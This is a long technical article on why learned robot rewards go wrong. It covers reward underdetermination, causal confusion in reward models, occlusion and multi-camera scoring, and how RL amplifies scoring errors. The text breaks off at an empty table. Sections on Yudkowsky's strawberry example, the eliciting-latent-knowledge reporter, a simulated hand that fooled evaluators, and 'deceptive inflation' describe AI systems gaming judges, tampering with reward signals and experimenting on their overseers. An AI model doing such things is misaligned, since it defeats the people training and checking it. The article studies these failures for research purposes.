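The potential must be 0 in any state that ends the episode. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and opening the drawer earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Suppose also that the potential is 0.5 while the robot grips the handle and 0 otherwise.

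| Episode | Original total | Rewards after shaping | Total after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip, open | 0.9 | 0.45, 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Grip, let go, grip, open | 0.729 | 0.45, −0.5, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.729 |

The robot gets an early reward for gripping the handle but loses it when it lets go or opens the drawer. The totals match because the potential is 0 at the start. A different starting potential would shift the total of every complete episode from that start by the same amount, so their order would not change. Skalse and colleagues credit the general proof to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

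A plain bonus of 0.45 for each grip, with nothing to pay back, would change the best policy. Gripping and then opening the drawer would earn 1.35, while gripping and letting go forever would earn

$$0.45\,(1+0.9^2+0.9^4+\dots)\approx 2.37$$

### When the robot or the room changes

Skalse and colleagues find that most of these kinds of data can determine an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, as the choice between pulling gently and yanking shows. Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy in a new environment, so it is harmless there.

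Ambiguity about how an action's reward divides among its outcomes can cause trouble after a move. Suppose that in the laboratory, pulling opens the drawer 80% of the time and the gripper slips the other 20%. The intended reward is 1 for opening and 0 for slipping, an average of 0.8. A reward of 0.5 for opening and 2 for slipping has the same average:

$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times2=0.8$$

Demonstrations in that laboratory can't distinguish the two rewards. In a kitchen with a sticky drawer that opens 30% of the time, the intended reward averages 0.3 and the other 1.55. A robot trained on the second reward would choose to pull sticky drawers over smooth ones.

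Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, then for any value one chooses, some reward fits the original data and gives the action that average value in the new environment. The result applies to data that show only each action's average value, including demonstrations, and assumes that the reward can depend on the outcome. It does not show that training is likely to find such a reward. Labelling individual episodes avoids the problem in this example because the opened drawer and the slip get separate labels.

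Even those labels do not cover situations the robot could not reach. If the top and bottom drawers in the laboratory are locked, the goals "middle drawer open" and "any drawer open" would produce the same labels in every possible episode. The ambiguity causes no errors until someone moves the robot to a cabinet with three unlocked drawers.

These results assume that people behave exactly as the models of their choices describe, and that the learner knows the full state. A real robot receives only images, which can make even more goals impossible to tell apart.

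### High test scores and poor policies

The theory shows which rewards could fit the signals. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested which ones a network learns. Its three main tasks were simulated. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target; in Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

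Each task already had a written reward. The researchers trained an expert policy on it and mixed in different amounts of random movement to produce good and bad episodes. They used a program to pick the better episode in each pair. They trained reward models on 780, 7,140 or 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained new policies on the learned rewards. The success rates below are averages over three runs.

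| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons, largest dataset | Success with 780 comparisons | With 7,140 | With 52,326 | Success with the written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning found policies that earned high learned rewards but performed the tasks badly. The Feeding reward learned from the largest dataset gave the policy trained on it an average total of 277, and the expert policy only 124. The model had learned to reward movement of the spoon in one direction, towards the mouth and past it, rather than closeness to the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In nearly all the training episodes, the spoon approached from the front, where moving in that direction also brings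 it closer to the mouth. The test episodes came from the same source, so high accuracy on them couldn't show which of the two the model had learned to reward.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The written reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds as inputs. High speed went with high reward slightly more often in the training data, and the policy pushed the speed far beyond anything in that data. When Tien and colleagues removed such distracting features, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Accuracy on new comparisons also rose slightly, so the data contained some evidence against the wrong goal. The wrong goal fitted the data almost as well as the right one but led to very different behaviour.

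Removing distracting features did not help in the Feeding task, where the model misused a feature that was relevant to the task. In the Itch Scratching task, performance rose sharply when the model received an explicit signal for whether the robot had completed a scratch, although the model could in principle have inferred this from its other inputs.

Tien and colleagues conclude that more data did not fix the problem. This matches the results on Reacher and Itch Scratching, but success on Feeding rose tenfold between the smallest and largest datasets. In a separate Feeding experiment, a policy trained on a learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received every relevant feature, but only 4.0% when some were missing, including what had happened to the food. A learned reward can therefore work on this task, but high accuracy on comparisons alone doesn't show that it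 will.

These experiments used small networks, hand-chosen features and answers from a program. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found similar confusion in reward models that learn from simulated camera images. The robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model preferred the larger cube.

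| Training | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, choices only | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Four tasks together, choices only | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Four tasks together, choices with reasons | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Before the swap, the single-task models were right at least 83% of the time. A score of 5% after the swap means the model nearly always relied on colour. Training on four tasks together helped even without reasons, probably because the larger cube was no longer always the same colour.

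The bottom row adds a written reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of features that describes each clip. Training pushes the model to account for the choice using features along that direction rather than others. In a version that used object data instead of images, increasing the number of choices per task from 200 to 2,000 without adding reasons made little difference. When only a quarter of the choices had reasons, accuracy on picking up was still 78%, compared with 54% for a single-task model trained without reasons.

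A program generated both the choices and the reasons, and the reason always named the correct feature. People may give vaguer or wrong reasons. The researchers have not tested the method on a physical robot.

### Can prior knowledge pick the right goal?

One objection is that other goals that fit the labels matter little unless a real model would learn one of them. Networks learn some patterns more readily than others, and a model trained on internet pictures and text already associates "open the middle drawer" with drawers rather than gripper movements.

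*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this reply. A robot learned how to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A language model read instructions such as "stay away from the laptop" and marked which of 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. Training then penalised the reward model if its output changed when the irrelevant numbers did. In simulation, a comparable method without these marks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. On a physical arm, the language model's marks reduced the average shortfall from the best available movement by 45%, and perfectly accurate marks reduced it by 59%.

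In the same experiments, the language model marked every relevant number when the instructions were clear, but about 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "stay away", the irrelevant share rose to 47%. The system tried to clarify vague instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, and found the right meaning 76% of the time. Deleting the unmarked numbers led to poor performance, because the reward model could not recover from a wrong mark.

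A network's built-in biases can also favour the wrong goal. In the cube experiment, the reward model received an instruction that named the larger cube, encoded by a pretrained language model, but still relied on colour. The image-processing part of the network had no comparable pretraining, so the result is weak evidence against reward models such as Robometer, which start from networks pretrained on images and text together. However, it does show that a correct instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will use the right visual feature.

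Prior knowledge probably helps most when the designers want something ordinary and the instruction describes it in full. Zhang and colleagues warn that language can leave out physical details, while goal images are sensitive to changes such as a new viewpoint. The instruction "Open the middle drawer", for example, doesn't specify how far to open it or whether the robot may knock over a glass on the way.

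### Choosing informative questions

Designers can also look for clips on which the remaining goals disagree. If the four drawer goals are equally likely and a share $p$ of them would call a clip a success, a correct label provides an average of

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. None of the first five clips provides any more information, because the goals agree on all of them. The top-drawer clip provides 0.81 bits. A clip in which the robot hooks the middle handle with open fingers and ends with its arm off to one side would provide a full bit, because only the two goals about drawers count it as a success. The top-drawer clip would then separate those two.

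This calculation works because the table lists the candidate goals and somebody can film the clips, but a learning system usually has to estimate its uncertainty from a network and choose among existing recordings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested this in six simple grid worlds with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Since good recordings end with the agent stopped at the goal, a reward model may learn to reward still water anywhere.

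Two standard ways of choosing informative comparisons often did no better than ordinary preference learning. The researchers' method places each chosen recording in a ranking of all the earlier ones, so one placement implies many comparisons. In a world with lava, its average true reward over five runs was 17.7, against 8.7 for ordinary preference learning and 13.3 and 9.8 for the two standard methods. The gains were smaller on some other tasks, and the statistical evidence is modest. The ranking method depends on consistent answers, because one mistaken placement produces many wrong comparisons.

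Collecting new behaviour during training doesn't always help either. Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten episodes from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with earlier ones, and updated the reward model and policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model was still accurate on comparisons, but the policy performed poorly. Singh and colleagues had more success asking about the images a classifier scored highest, but on different tasks and with a different kind of reward.

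A robot can instead ask about a feature directly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. Their model gives a demonstration $\tau$ the probability

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

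where $\phi_i$ measures a feature such as distance to the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the demonstrations. If it is zero, either factor could be the reason.

The system looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. The person is then attending to those features, so the new demonstrations show whether they care about them. In simulation and in a user study with a physical arm, the system recovered the intended reward significantly better with these questions than with random ones.

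The method can generate questions only about features on its list, which a designer or a language model must supply. It may also miss a feature that never varied in training. If the laptop always stood in the same corner, far from every path, the distances might vary so little that the method would treat them as carefully controlled by the person.

Skalse and colleagues also suggest that most kinds of data seem to leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so combining them may help less than collecting data in several environments. For the drawer robot, unlocking the other two drawers or using a different cabinet could rule out more wrong goals than another thousand clips of the original setup.

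## The object, the image and the person who judges

An informative clip rules out a wrong goal only if its label is correct. For the drawer robot, the label comes at the end of a chain:

drawer → camera image → person's belief → key press

The person sees an image of a drawer, decides whether the drawer looks open, and presses a key. A mistake at any of these steps can change the label, and recording more clips won't help if people keep making the same mistake.

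*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour, describes a human verdict as the label closest to the intended task. Many systems use such verdicts to train a reward model, whose scores are one step further from the physical object, such as a drawer.

### A strawberry on a pedestal

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), a short essay on advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines designers who want a machine to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person places various objects on the pedestal, and a second person presses a button when they see what looks like a strawberry there. Later the machine supplies its own objects. If it makes a plastic strawberry that fools the second person, the button press still records a success.

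The designers try to indicate which objects are strawberries through the second person's judgments and button presses. The same labels also fit "objects from strawberry farms", "objects that make this person think of a strawberry" and "anything that results in a button press".

In a companion piece, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), Yudkowsky distinguishes a goal about the pixels from a goal about whatever caused them. Holding a picture of a strawberry up to the webcam achieves only the goal about the pixels. *Environmental goals*, a page on Arbital, a wiki about AI safety and mathematics, calls the intended kind of goal environmental and gives the example of putting an apricot on a plate. A person's button press is a good reward as long as only a real apricot can cause it. It stops being a good reward when the machine can make convincing fakes or can tamper with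 the reward by reaching the button itself.

The same reward can therefore work for a limited robot and fail for a more capable one. Arbital proposes a test, which it describes as untried. Designers first restrict the machine's actions so that it can earn the reward only by achieving the intended goal, then widen them to include easier ways to earn the reward. For the drawer robot, they could at first keep the arm out of the space in front of the camera.

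A success classifier can score only the image. Given unlimited labels, the output that minimises its cross-entropy is

$$p^*(o)=P(\text{label is success}\mid o)$$

Suppose the robot's forearm covers the drawer, and the drawer is open in 30% of such images. If people working from the same video label the drawer open 80% of the time, the best possible classifier gives these images a score of 0.8. If someone standing beside the cabinet labels them instead, it gives them 0.3. The second score matches how often the drawer is open, but an open drawer and a shut one still get the same score if their images look alike.

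### Do later links predict the labels better?

Yudkowsky's argument goes further than images. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Each link affects the label only through the links after it, so a concept about a later link predicts the labels at least as well as one about an earlier link.
2. Training favours concepts that predict the labels well.
3. A capable enough learner can form concepts about the later links, including the judge and the button.
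4. Such a learner may therefore come to represent "what gets the button pressed" instead of "strawberry".

If the chain is accurate, the first step is a theorem of information theory:

$$H(\text{press}\mid\text{belief})\le H(\text{press}\mid\text{image})\le H(\text{press}\mid\text{drawer})$$

$H$ is the learner's average uncertainty about the key press once it knows the item after the vertical bar. In Yudkowsky's example, a labeller slips on a banana peel and accidentally marks a scarf as a strawberry. A learner could predict that label from the peel on the floor, but not from any fact about strawberries.

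Real setups don't always form this chain. A person standing beside the cabinet sees the drawer directly, so their label doesn't depend on the robot's image, and the image may predict the label worse than the drawer's position does. The learner also needs evidence about the later link. A classifier that receives cropped images of a cabinet gets no view of the peel, so it can learn only the human errors that those images predict. "At least as well" also allows a tie, which happens if the judge never makes a mistake.

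The second step leaves out the cost of a more complicated concept. One way to include it is to count the bits needed to write down a rule plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes, and to prefer the smaller total. Suppose a robot fooled the judge in 20 of 1,000 labels. A learner that keeps the concept "drawer open" and treats those 20 as noise pays about

$$1000\,\big(-0.02\log_2 0.02-0.98\log_2 0.98\big)\approx 141\text{ bits}$$

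Even a model of the judge that predicts every error is preferred only if it adds less than 141 bits of complexity, about as much information as 18 characters of plain text. A full account of human psychology will exceed that limit, but a rule such as "also says yes when the arm hides the drawer" might not.

The saving grows with the amount of data. If the errors follow a pattern, a million labels at the same error rate would save about 141,000 bits, which could offset the extra bits needed for a much more detailed model of the judge. Random slips save nothing because no model can predict them. Neural networks don't literally minimise this total, so it is only a guide to what kind of model training might favour.

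The *added* complexity may also be small if the learner already has a model of people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a system that predicts the future and so must already model human behaviour. A component trained on human answers could reuse that model. Reward models built on vision-language models start from networks trained on a great deal of human writing, so they could reuse a model of people in the same way.

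Christiano, Cotra and Xu nevertheless answer Yudkowsky directly that labelling errors are probably not the main obstacle. They see several ways to reduce or tolerate errors:

- Penalise an answer only when a person is confident that an alternative is better.
- Train another model to point out how the person might be wrong.
- Find the few labels that tip the learner towards modelling the judge, then recheck or discard them.

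In the example above, discarding the 20 mistaken labels removes the whole 141-bit advantage. They also note that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach the intended concept, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. Robot video is far from that standard, since about a third of the public videos in Chen's sample were too ambiguous to label. Discarding surprising labels could also remove correct ones, since a correct label on an unusual success may look like an outlier.

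They worry more about which concept training leads to when both fit perfectly. Clean labels don't determine that, so it is a form of the underdetermination discussed earlier. If training already favours the object, a few errors probably won't matter.

The third step has the least support from robotics so far. Reward models make cruder mistakes. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer scored opening the upper drawer about as highly as opening the middle one, an error that can be explained without assuming that Robometer had modelled the labeller. Yudkowsky expects the problem to appear only above some level of capability, perhaps in a system that learned about strawberries during development and about its labeller later. Today's robots therefore neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

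It is also unclear what would count as confirmation. In a discussion on Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, one contributor doubts that people can state such problems clearly before specifying what a goal or a concept is. Someone replying concedes that the idea of a separate goal is harder to apply to a policy network trained by reinforcement learning. A robot with its own reward model is an easier case, since researchers can at least run that model on a staged fake and read the score.

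### Why an experiment gives the wrong answer

A learner that is unsure which goal the designers meant could try to find out by experiment. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to "success means the drawer is open", with a 2% rate of labelling errors, and 10% to "success means the judge believes the drawer is open". It arranges its arm so that a shut drawer looks open, and the judge presses "yes". The first hypothesis gave that answer a 2% chance. If the second gave it 98%, the probability that success means an open drawer falls to

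$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx 0.16$$

The learner has correctly inferred how the labels arise but misunderstood what the designers want. If it then presses the key itself while the judge can see that the drawer is shut, the result favours "success means a key press" over both other explanations.

More experiments of this kind make things worse, because each one interferes with the channel meant to carry information about the goal. Yudkowsky suggests describing the possible goals to the designers before trying any of them. A person who would fall for the trick on video can still say whether they want the drawer to be open or only to look open.

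### Simple concepts, familiar methods and honest reports

That question is easy to answer, but a learner may not be able to ask it, because a policy made of 250 million numbers doesn't include a list of the goals it might be pursuing. Yudkowsky considers two other approaches that don't require conversation.

One approach is to make the learner explain the labels using a simple property of the object, without going through its model of the judge. Designers might also cap the complexity of the concept it learns once it has learned strawberries well enough. Yudkowsky worries that a very capable learner could find properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a model of how the judge will react to it. He still thinks the problem may be solvable and that researchers could start on it with current methods.

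Today's robots can learn an unintended concept if they favour the simplest one that fits the images. For example, reward models have relied on a cube's colour instead of its size.

The other approach is conservatism, reaching the goal only in ways that closely resemble the successful examples. If the strawberry always came from the supermarket, the machine should buy the same brand from the same shop. A conservative drawer robot would grasp the middle handle with its arm to one side, as in the demonstrations, and would not try holding the arm in front of the camera. It would also reject faster or gentler movements that nobody had demonstrated, though finding such movements is often the reason for using reinforcement learning. A measure of resemblance that uses only camera images can also miss the same physical differences.

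Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a way to find out from the system itself what happened. They imagine a system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the system must somehow represent the swap or the interference, so it holds information that the people lack.

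The proposal is to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The training questions come from cases that people can judge with confidence. Two very different reporters could pass this training. A *direct translator* puts the system's own information into human terms, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage. The drawer version looks like this:

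| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Open drawer in plain view | Open | Open |
| Shut drawer in plain view | Shut | Shut |
| Shut drawer that looks open on camera | Shut | Open |

The first two rows don't distinguish between the reporters. The third row would, but a judge who sees only the camera image will label it "open", so training will favour the human simulator.

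The diamond thought experiment assumes a system that has information the person lacks. A reward model that receives only one blocked view has no extra information. A robot that also measures how far its gripper has closed might have some, because if the fingers are touching each other, they aren't holding a handle.

### The hand in front of the camera

A robot can benefit from its judge's mistakes without understanding the judge. The best-known example comes from the work on human comparisons that also produced the backflip. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

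The trick works because a camera image loses depth. In a simple camera model, a point $x$ centimetres to the side and $z$ centimetres away appears at a position proportional to $x/z$. An object 10 centimetres to the side and 100 away appears at the same place as a hand 8 centimetres to the side and 80 away:

$$\frac{10}{100}=\frac{8}{80}$$

The hand seems to be on the object while it is still about 20 centimetres short of it.

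Ordinary training on comparisons is enough to produce this behaviour if the hand happens to line up with the object in some early clips and people prefer those clips. OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators", but nothing in the account suggests that the policy contained a model of a person.

The designers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth more easily, and report that this addressed the problem. The learning method could stay the same because the fault lay in what people could see. The designers describe the lines as a fix for this particular problem, and give no figures for how often the false grasp occurred before or after. Lines that show depth wouldn't reveal a loose grip or an object hidden behind the arm.

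### Judges who see only part of the scene

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this kind of failure into a general theory. They mention the simulated hand as an earlier case of people misreading what they saw. In their model, a person compares two episodes but sees only part of each. The person forms a belief about what happened and tends to choose the episode with the higher expected value under that belief. Learning from unlimited comparisons then produces not the true total reward $G$ but

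$$G_{\text{obs}}(e)=\sum_{e'}B\big(e'\mid O(e)\big)\,G(e')$$

up to a constant. $O(e)$ is what the person sees of episode $e$, and $B$ is the probability that the person gives to each episode $e'$ that might lie behind it. The policy learns to do well on this average, so it learns to produce episodes that look good.

The person overestimates an episode when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher than $G$ and underestimates it when $G_{\text{obs}}$ is lower. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the learned policy with a truly optimal one:

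- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy increases the average overestimate and looks better to the person.
- *Overjustification*: the policy reduces the average underestimate, but does so at the expense of true reward.

They compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending the whole weekly meeting on a detailed account of last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but no time is left to plan the next steps.

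The table shows both failures for the drawer robot. An open drawer is worth 1 and a shut one 0. In the first pair of rows, pulling works 60% of the time with the drawer in view and 50% of the time with the arm in the way. When the arm hides the drawer, a trusting judge thinks there is an 80% chance it is open. In the second pair, the pull works 90% of the time, but a sceptical judge thinks a hidden drawer has only a 50% chance of being open. Moving the arm aside afterwards shows the result but takes time, which subtracts 0.1.

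| Judge | Behaviour | True value | Value to the judge | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Pull with the drawer in view | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusting | Pull with the arm in the way | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sceptical | Pull with the arm in the way | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Sceptical | Pull, then move the arm aside | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

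Training with the trusting judge favours the hidden pull, which is deceptive inflation. Training with the sceptical judge favours the pull that ends with a demonstration, which is overjustification.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the learned policy is best by the judge's values but not truly best, and the optimal policy it is compared with is not best by the judge's values. They assume that a given episode always produces the same observations. The core of the argument is short. For any policy,

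$$\text{value to the judge}-\text{true value}=\text{average overestimate}-\text{average underestimate}$$

The learned policy has a higher value to the judge than the optimal policy does, but a lower true value. The judged value minus the true value is therefore larger for the learned policy, which requires a higher overestimate or a lower underestimate.

The theorem covers optimal policies and unlimited comparisons, so it does not show how quickly a real robot would reach this behaviour. The definition of "deceptive" depends only on the judge's errors, not on any intention to deceive.

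One remedy is to make the judge's beliefs more accurate. If the trusting judge knew that the hidden pull works half the time, its value would be 0.50 and training would favour the pull in plain view. Lang and colleagues note that the gap disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy and how the environment behaves, but they consider this unrealistic. Designers could get part of the benefit by telling judges what was behind the arm in a sample of episodes, although the sample would go out of date as the policy changed.

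Another way is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the judge sees and believes. The researchers tested this with simulated judges and a program that installs software. When the program hid its error messages, an optimistic judge took their absence as a good sign and rated it well. An overly suspicious judge led the program to produce long, unwanted logs. Accounting for the judge's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of four settings where ordinary learning had failed, though the researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck.

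Even a perfect model of the judge can leave the goal ambiguous. Suppose the robot's arm hides a drawer, and a judge who thinks there is an 80% chance the drawer is open values it at 0.8. The judge might value an open drawer at 1 and a shut one at 0, but values of 0.75 for open and 1 for shut would give the same average. If the judge never sees behind the arm, we can learn only that average from the judge's comparisons.

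### More cameras and a sense of touch

The direct remedy is to show the judge more. Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated system might fool every sensor, and they think it dangerous to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. For present robots, the more practical question is whether their reward models make good use of a second view.

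A change of camera viewpoint alone can change a reward model's score. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) scored the same simulated episodes from two cameras. Rewards from ReWiND, an earlier progress model, changed by 18.5%, while those from a new model designed to ignore such differences changed by 3.2%. A stable score can still be wrong if the model makes the same error from both cameras.

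Missing evidence is harder for reward models to handle. In their comparison of these models, Liang and colleagues also hid the camera view that showed the decisive change. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well models identified the direction of progress, Robometer fell from 0.58 to 0.53 and RoboReward 4B from 0.25 to 0.19. When no view showed the task at all, most of the models that compare pairs of moments still indicated progress. None of the models had an output for insufficient evidence.

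Designers often average the scores from several cameras. *RMTL* (2026) observes that a gripper may hide a cube from one camera and uses the mean score from six viewpoints as the reward. At one instant, the six scores differed substantially. The mean smooths such differences, but a camera with no useful view counts as much as one with a clear view. Suppose a shut drawer correctly scores 0.1 from all six cameras. If the robot's arm then blocks two of them and their scores rise to 0.9, the mean rises to about 0.37 even though the drawer is still shut.

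Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, found that averaging scores across cameras can be worse than using one good camera. They tested Robometer on simulated cube picking. The correlation for its scores was 0.79 using the best camera alone, 0.43 after averaging that camera's scores with the worst camera's, and 0.50 after averaging the scores from all five.

They then adapted Robometer to process two synchronised views together, along with each camera's position. One of their tasks was stacking cubes, where a cube on top of another can look much like a cube behind it. Across four simulated tasks, the error in estimated progress was 41% to 69% lower than when they averaged the scores of a model trained on single views. On three physical tasks with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, it was about 21% lower.

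Tu and colleagues point out that a camera's position helps a model interpret what is in the picture but can't reveal what the arm has hidden. Each result comes from one training run, and the physical recordings contained no failures. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the new scores, so it is unknown whether the scores would be harder for a robot to exploit.

A model can also generate a missing view. In *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), objects partly hide a cabinet from the main camera while a robot tries to open its middle drawer. A policy can reasonably use a generated second view, though it is a guess, to help it choose a movement. A reward model would need to be more careful, because a generated image of an open drawer is not evidence that the drawer opened.

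The written scoring rules in *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) deal with disagreement more cautiously than an average does. They cover a front camera and two wrist cameras:

- The wrist views often take priority on whether a grasp is real.
- A failure visible from any one camera can override the others.
- Inconclusive evidence counts as no change in progress.

Under these rules, the robot would gain nothing by blocking two or all three of the cameras. But the rules describe how a scorer should judge, and a trained model may not apply them reliably.

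Cameras cannot capture some facts about a task. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on pressure patterns from sensors in the robot's fingertips. In one gear assembly episode, a camera-based model's score rose quickly but stopped rising once the gripper reached the gear, while the touch-based model's score kept rising until the robot finished.

On a physical arm, one set of policies received only a person's success labels as reward, and another received the labels plus the touch score. Adding the touch score raised success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. Success at picking up a peg rose by 45 percentage points, but success at inserting it rose by only 10. These comparisons show that touch adds useful information to a success label, but not how much better it is than a camera-based score, which the physical experiments did not include. The model also needs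 new demonstrations for every task.

Touch data also misses some information. The top and middle handles of a cabinet may feel identical, so a touch score could reward the robot for choosing the wrong drawer. Wu and colleagues also rescale each recording to remove absolute force, which helps the model transfer to new objects but discards the difference between a gentle grip and a crushing one. *OmniTacTune* (2026) uses touch more narrowly. Its reward encourages stable contact and heavily penalises unsafe contact, while a human operator still decides whether the robot has completed the task.

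## How training turns scoring errors into behaviour

Better cameras and touch sensors can reduce scoring errors, but no reward model is free of them. When a reward model scores a mistake too highly, the effect on the robot's behaviour depends on how often the robot already makes that mistake and how the mistake's score compares with the scores of the robot's other attempts.

Luo and colleagues worked out this comparison and tested it on the drawer task, with the upper drawer already partly open at the start. They sort episodes into three outcomes. In a success, the robot opens the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. In a wrong-drawer failure, it falls short of that distance but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The remaining episodes are other failures, and in most of them the robot achieves little.

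### Which outcomes grow

Many training methods reward a policy while penalising it for moving away from the policy it started as, $\pi_0$. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase the reward.

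The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the initial probability of each episode $\tau$ by a factor that depends on its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Before training, 17.2% of the drawer episodes are successes, 14.1% are wrong-drawer failures and 68.7% are other failures. Robometer gives the successes an average score of 0.64 and the wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all episodes is 0.32, so the other failures must average about 0.18. If every episode with the same outcome had the same score and $\beta$ were 1, the new share of wrong-drawer failures would be

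$$\frac{0.141\,e^{0.61}}{0.172\,e^{0.64}+0.141\,e^{0.61}+0.687\,e^{0.18}}\approx0.18$$

The table repeats the calculation for each outcome as the penalty gets weaker.

| $\beta$ | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 38% | 28% | 33% | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% | 0.62 |
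| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0.64 |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common alongside successes, even though Robometer scores them slightly lower. Training reinforces attempts that score above the policy's average, and the many poor attempts keep that average low. The share of wrong-drawer failures grows until the average passes 0.61, and by then the robot opens the wrong drawer in more than a third of episodes.

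The last row is the least realistic, because real scores vary within each outcome. Strong optimisation favours the episodes with the very highest scores, so success falls if most of those open the wrong drawer. This happened in a restricted version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of the random noise that the policy turns into movements. In two runs with one learning algorithm, successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

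By the same arithmetic, a better starting policy is safer. If 90% of the initial episodes succeeded and the rest were split evenly between the two kinds of failure, the average score would be about 0.616, just above the 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer, so training would make that mistake less common. Both drawer policies that Luo and colleagues trained started with success rates below 25%, so their experiments don't test this case.

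Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same rule for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree earn more reward on average than answers that correct the user. They also show that the size of the change depends on how mixed the initial behaviour is, so a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs will change little. For the drawer robot, the formula implies that an outcome the initial policy never produces will still have zero probability after training.

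Real training can create new behaviour, so the formula is only an approximation. In the main experiments, Luo and colleagues also limited changes to the policy in a different way, by adjusting the learning rate to keep each update small. To compare the formula with the results, they reweighted the initial episodes until the average reward had risen as much as in training. For Robometer, this predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

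### Success and wrong-drawer failures rise together

For the main comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same initial policy on different rewards and tested each resulting policy from 512 starting conditions. The true signal is the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer is open, as a fraction of 54 millimetres, capped at 1. Robometer's published recipe combines its progress scores with a penalty for every step, and stops counting once its estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. The table shows changes in percentage points, with margins of error of roughly 3 to 5 points.

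| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
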